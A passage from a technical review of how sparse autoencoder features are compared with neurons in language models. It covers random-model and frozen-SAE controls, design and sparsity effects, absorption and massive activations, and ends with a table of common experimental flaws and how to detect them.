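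SAE features from random models may score well on interpretability because a random model still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a single word, and a description such as "the word *however*" will be accurate. To check for such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not increase. The features in trained models were therefore more abstract, but the interpretability score didn't capture this. Heap and colleagues stress that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

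The study didn't test neurons, which leaves an important gap in the evidence that typical SAE features are easier to understand than neurons. A neuron with random weights probably responds to a mixture of many words, so it should be hard to describe. If so, SAE features would already be easier to describe than neurons in an untrained model, and only the increase in this advantage after training would be evidence about learned concepts. Running the same test on both in a model with random weights would measure the initial advantage (proposal).

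Random models are also a useful control for probes, as in Karvonen and colleagues' test on Pythia-1B. If a random model does almost as well as a trained one on a task, we learn little about either neurons or SAEs from that task.

### SAEs that stay partly random

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on the output of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B, each with about 74,000 features, and compared them with three restricted versions:

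- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions that features write stay at random values, and the encoder learns normally.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when features are active stay random, apart from a threshold.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder directions may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The paper's headline figures compare full training with the restricted version that scored best on each measure. The best restricted version scored 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

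The full results for one SAE design show that no single restricted version does this well on everything. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
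| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The version that matches the trained SAE on editing scores well below it on probing, especially with five features, and the version that comes closest on probing scores far below it on editing. Any one score could be misleading, but a random dictionary would have trouble passing all the tests at once.

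For 1-D probes, the frozen encoder is the most relevant control, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. The frozen decoder scored 0.69, but its encoder was fully trained, so that score doesn't show that random detectors are good. The frozen encoder scored 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for the raw coordinates of this layer. Training the encoder therefore seems to improve the best single feature.

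The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and 0.6 is enough to pass Shabalin and Piotrowski's lower threshold for a copy of a neuron. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, the probing score fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores are still surprisingly high, so the paper's main point holds in a weaker form.

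With five features, the trained SAEs were 3 to 8 per cent more accurate than the best restricted version. In five of six combinations of layer and SAE design, this gap was wider than with one feature. Trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing, although each comparison used only three training runs. "Matching" is therefore too strong a word for many of the results. The editing scores in the other two layers tested, one of them in a Llama model, are all close to 0.5, the score for swapping nothing, so they provide little evidence about any version.

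Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train these restricted versions on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and compare them with the full SAE on each measure separately. A comparison with neurons should include the restricted versions too. If neurons beat a fully trained SAE, but that SAE doesn't beat the version with a frozen encoder, the SAE may have failed to learn.

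### How a poor SAE can make SAEs look bad

Neurons come with the model, but an SAE depends on many choices by the people who train it. A comparison with one poorly chosen SAE can therefore underestimate what SAEs can do.

The number of active features per token is one choice that can affect the result. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, Korznikov and colleagues measured how closely an SAE's learned directions matched the true ones. For an SAE that keeps the k largest features on each token, the average similarity was 0.64 with k = 20 and 0.83 with k = 100. On real activations, Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes performed better when the SAE had more active features.

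The design of the SAE can matter even more. Korznikov and colleagues built another artificial dataset with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, most of them rare, and gave every SAE the correct feature count and sparsity. The design that keeps the k largest features recovered 43 per cent of the true ones. Three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The k-largest design did not outperform the others on real activations, so no design is a safe default.

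Two problems lower the scores of single features in particular. *Splitting* divides a concept among narrower features, as with the apostrophes in the first section. In *absorption*, a general feature stops responding in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, an SAE might have one feature for French cities and another for Paris. Both should be active on "Paris". But if the Paris feature's direction also includes the direction for French cities, the SAE can reconstruct the vector with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If 30 per cent of the positive texts are about Paris, the feature for French cities is inactive on all of them, and its AUC can't exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

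If the question is whether a single unit captures the concept, a low score caused by splitting or absorption is a valid result for that SAE. It doesn't show that SAEs in general can't isolate the concept, since a smaller dictionary might have captured it in one feature. A steep rise in AUC from one feature to two or five suggests splitting or absorption, and testing several dictionary sizes shows whether it persists.

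*Massive activations* are a less obvious problem. On a few tokens, often the first one in a text, a few entries of the layer output are so large that they dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction almost perfectly and still miss much of the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the main direction, which made up only about 0.11 per cent of the total.

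The SAEs also waste features on the dominant direction. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on a massive-activation token pointed partly along it. Different training runs built the direction from different features, and removing one of them did a lot of damage. As a result, the features that seemed most important were the least reproducible. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

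Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred in another run, compared with 4 to 39.5 per cent without this step. For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude features that point partly along the dominant direction. This raised the success rate of edits to subject-verb agreement from 0 to 32 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and from 0 to 9 per cent in GPT-2.

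With 20 features, average probing accuracy over four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Massive activations are therefore a serious problem for tests that select features by their influence on the model, such as circuit tracing, but they probably matter less for probing labelled concepts. They are also unlikely to explain why the SAE did worse than neurons in Llama 8B, because that SAE came from Llama Scope, where the unexplained share of the variance is almost the same with and without the dominant direction. They are more likely to affect new SAEs trained without normalisation.

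Because of these problems, each vector should have several SAEs. A reasonable minimum is two designs, three sparsity levels and two dictionary sizes (proposal). For a layer output in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, training these twelve SAEs would take six days on one GPU, at 12 hours each. It is fairer to choose one SAE on a separate set of development tasks, then report its results on the remaining tasks along with the range for the other eleven. Picking the best of the twelve for each task would give SAEs twelve times as many chances to win. If neurons beat all twelve, one bad SAE is a much less likely explanation.

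### Common flaws and how to detect them

| Flaw | Direction of the bias | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs or layer outputs serve as "neurons" | Towards SAE features | Check whether the units come before the down-projection |
| The SAE and the neurons come from different vectors | Either way | Add an SAE trained on the neurons |
| Only one method can pool over tokens | Towards that method | Repeat the test with the last token for all methods |
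| The search ranks units by raw difference in means | Towards units with large values | Rank by training AUC and see if the winners change |
| Test data influence the choice of unit | Usually towards the larger set | Shuffle the labels and look for a test AUC above 0.5 |
| The validation set is small | Towards the smaller set, in test scores | Add validation texts and see if the test AUC rises |
| One set has many more units | Towards the larger set | Plot the test AUC against the number of units searched, and rotate the neurons |
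| Positive and negative activations stay in one unit | Against gated neurons | Split every raw unit by sign |
| The study uses one SAE, or an unsuitable sparsity level | Usually against SAEs | Vary the design, sparsity, size and seed |
| The SAE splits or absorbs concepts | Against SAEs in 1-D tests | Look for a steep rise from one feature to five |
| Massive activations dominate SAE training | Against SAEs in tests of influence, but towards them in explained variance | Measure the error outside the dominant direction |
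| Positive texts differ in length or punctuation | Towards whichever units track the difference | Probe with the length alone, and test on edited texts |
| Interpretability scores have no random baseline | Probably towards SAE features | Score both kinds of unit in a random model |
| An ablation of SAE features includes reconstruction damage | Exaggerates the features' effect | Insert the reconstruction without removing a feature |
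| Separate intervals overlap, and the study calls it a tie | Towards finding no difference | Use a paired bootstrap over tasks |
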